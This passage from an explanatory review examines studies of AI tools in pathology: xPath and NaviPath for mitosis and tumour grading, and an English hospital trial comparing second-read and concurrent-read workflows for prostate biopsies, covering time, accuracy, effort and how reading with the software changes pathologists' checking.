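Another approach is to organise the evidence so that pathologists can check the most important parts first. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, built a tool for grading meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. Pathologists normally have to look for several features across many slides. xPath arranges its findings in layers:

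1. The top layer shows a suggested grade, with an arrow pointing to the criterion that decided it.
2. Below the grade are eight criteria, such as the number of mitoses and the presence of dead tissue.
3. Opening a criterion brings up image samples that support the finding. For mitoses, each sample has a probability, a confidence level and a heatmap.
4. Clicking on a sample takes the pathologist to its place on the slide. They can accept it, reject it or mark it as uncertain, and xPath updates the suggested grade.

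This arrangement can save a lot of checking when the grade is high. Twenty mitoses within a set area are enough for grade 3, the highest. If xPath has found 30, the pathologist can confirm 20 and stop. The pathologist can't stop early when the grade is low, because a feature that the software missed elsewhere on the slide could raise it.

NaviPath, which Gu and some of the same colleagues built later, arranges its suggestions by magnification. It starts with boxes 2.5 millimetres wide. These contain boxes about 0.4 millimetres wide, which in turn contain individual cells that might be mitoses. Pathologists can jump from one box to the next instead of dragging the slide across the screen.

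Both teams compared their tool with an ordinary slide viewer. Most of the participants were trainees.

| | xPath | NaviPath |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 15 |
| Average time per case or slide without AI | 5 min 56 s | 10 min 27 s |
| Average time with AI | 7 min 13 s | 13 min 8 s |
| Accuracy without AI | 7 of 12 grades correct | 18% of mitoses found |
| Accuracy with AI | 17 of 20 grades correct | 61% of mitoses found |

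Neither tool saved time. Participants in the xPath study took 77 seconds longer with AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). Gu and colleagues observed that the pathologists followed their usual routine and then clicked through the software's evidence, so the checking replaced little of their usual reading.

The test may have been unfair to xPath, because the cases required little searching and so left little time to save. Each case had only two pieces of tissue from a standard slide, and sometimes matching pieces with an extra stain. A real case often has more than ten slides and takes a typical trainee about an hour. But more tissue would also mean more evidence to check.

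The improvement in grading with xPath could easily be due to chance, since there were only 32 readings. The mistakes are more informative. In all three wrong grades with xPath, participants spent most of their effort checking the evidence it displayed and missed features it hadn't detected. One said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself."

The NaviPath result is stronger. Participants found far more mitoses, and the share of their marked cells that were mitoses rose from 40% to 78%. Both improvements were statistically significant. In the same areas of tissue, the software alone found 51% of the mitoses, and 64% of the cells it marked were mitoses. The participants may have improved on the software's results, but the difference could be due to chance. The slides came from dogs with mammary tumours, and nobody has shown that the gains would be as large in human cases.

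Gu and colleagues also report that participants saw more than twice as many mitoses per minute with NaviPath. This figure counts every mitosis in the areas they visited, whether or not they recognised it. Because the software led them to areas with many mitoses, the figure would have risen even if they had identified no more of them, and it doesn't mean that they finished a slide in half the time.

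Both groups felt the work took less effort with AI. With NaviPath, the average rating for mental effort fell from 5.1 to 2.9 out of 7. With xPath, the reported rating fell from 3.7 to 0.9, although 0.9 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Less tiring work is valuable, especially late in the day, but a hospital that asked only how hard the work felt could wrongly conclude that its pathologists were working faster.

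Explanations also take time to read. In NaviPath, pathologists could open a card with a probability, a confidence level and a heatmap for each suspected mitosis. They rated the card useful (5.9 out of 7), but it required more effort than any other part of the tool. Four participants ignored the written descriptions of larger areas because the software's ranking numbers were quicker to use. With xPath, participants rated the probability and the confidence level low for helpfulness (3.8 and 3.9 out of 7), but this was partly because the text was too small to read easily, so the ratings don't show that confidence cues are useless to pathologists.

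Participants using NaviPath could judge most suspected mitoses at a glance, and they opened a median of only eight cells for a closer look. Explanation cards are probably best used for these closer looks, since they then add no time to easy flags and may help with the few difficult ones. Gu and colleagues also mention a system by Lindvall and colleagues that draws on a technique for showing images in rapid succession, which could reduce the time spent moving between flags.

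### What affected reporting times in English hospitals

In Articulate Pro, data entry and compulsory reviews made the second-read phase hard to sustain. The hospital that abandoned it after 11 cases had joined the study later than the others, and its pathologists had little experience with AI. Routine use wouldn't require the study's data entry, so this failure doesn't show that second reads are unworkable.

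The reviews give a closer estimate of the work that checking adds. At one of the hospitals that completed the phase, 36% of cases needed a stain or another pathologist's opinion because of a disagreement with the software. That hospital handles about 1,000 prostate biopsy cases a year, so the same rules would lead to around seven extra reviews a week. A hospital could choose looser rules, but then it would resolve fewer disagreements.

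In the concurrent phase, only that hospital had a statistically significant fall in turnaround time. Its average went from 163 hours to 131, a fall of 30 hours after adjustment (95% confidence interval 20 to 41).

About 25 hours of the 30-hour fall in turnaround time came after the laboratory had passed the slides to the pathologist. All four pathologists there had shorter overall turnaround times. Faster reading can't explain a change that large, because a pathologist spends minutes on each slide and the rest of the time is waiting.

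Fewer stains probably explain some of the 25-hour reduction, since each stain means a wait. But the share of cases with a stain fell by only 15 percentage points at this hospital. If that were the only cause, each avoided stain would have had to save about a week. Other changes between the two phases, such as a smaller backlog, may have contributed.

This hospital also had the best technical setup. Its pathologists could open the AI directly from the laboratory's main computer system and see results in real time. Another hospital sent its slides to the AI overnight, and pathologists viewed the results in a separate list. Opening a second program takes time even when there are no flags to check. Browning and colleagues suggest that integration may have helped, but this hospital also had the most cases in the study and the longest experience with the software, so the results can't separate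 these explanations.

Technical failures seem to have been uncommon. The study excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because the AI was unavailable or hadn't received the slides. The researchers didn't systematically record every technical problem, so the count may omit shorter delays.

The time a pathologist spends on a case is also separate from how soon the report comes out. At the hospital that prepares its reports for a scheduled meeting, AI could save a pathologist ten minutes and the report might still come out on the same day. A report could also come out sooner because the case spent less time waiting for a stain, even if the pathologist spent longer on the slides. To measure how long checking takes, researchers would need to time the pathologists' work on each case, including any return to it after a stain or second opinion.

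### Second read or concurrent read

A second read preserves the pathologist's first opinion, but that opinion isn't always independent of the software. The Articulate Pro pathologist, for example, held off ordering a stain to wait for the software. Waiting also delays the laboratory's start on the stain.

Expecting a second read by the AI could make other pathologists more cautious. At one hospital, 9.2% of cases had an inconclusive diagnosis in the second-read phase, compared with 6.0% before AI and 3.9% in the concurrent phase. Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have overthought cases to avoid being proved wrong by the software, though the difference could also be due to chance.

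A concurrent read removes the independent first opinion. Gu and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists' findings were more closely aligned when they saw AI suggestions from the start. This can make reports more consistent, but it also makes it easier for one wrong suggestion to influence everyone who sees it.

Concurrent reading takes less time because AI can direct the search and the pathologist doesn't have to go back to a finished case. It was also easier to sustain, and all three hospitals completed the concurrent phase. But much of the possible time saving comes from reading unflagged tissue less carefully. If pathologists still examine everything, as Browning and colleagues recommend, concurrent reading will save less time.

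A hospital could start with second reads and switch to concurrent reads once its pathologists have learned where the software tends to make mistakes. Browning and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the length of the first stage depends on each pathologist's experience. The hospital could then return to second reads for a sample of cases, particularly after a software update, to check whether the pathologists and the software still make different mistakes.

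Using second reads only for benign diagnoses, as Galen Second Read does, would take less time. In the two hospitals that completed the second-read phase, pathologists would have needed to open the AI for only 67 of the 386 cases. They would still have caught the one missed cancer and the one inconclusive case. But they would have missed all 19 changes of grade, including three that could have affected treatment.
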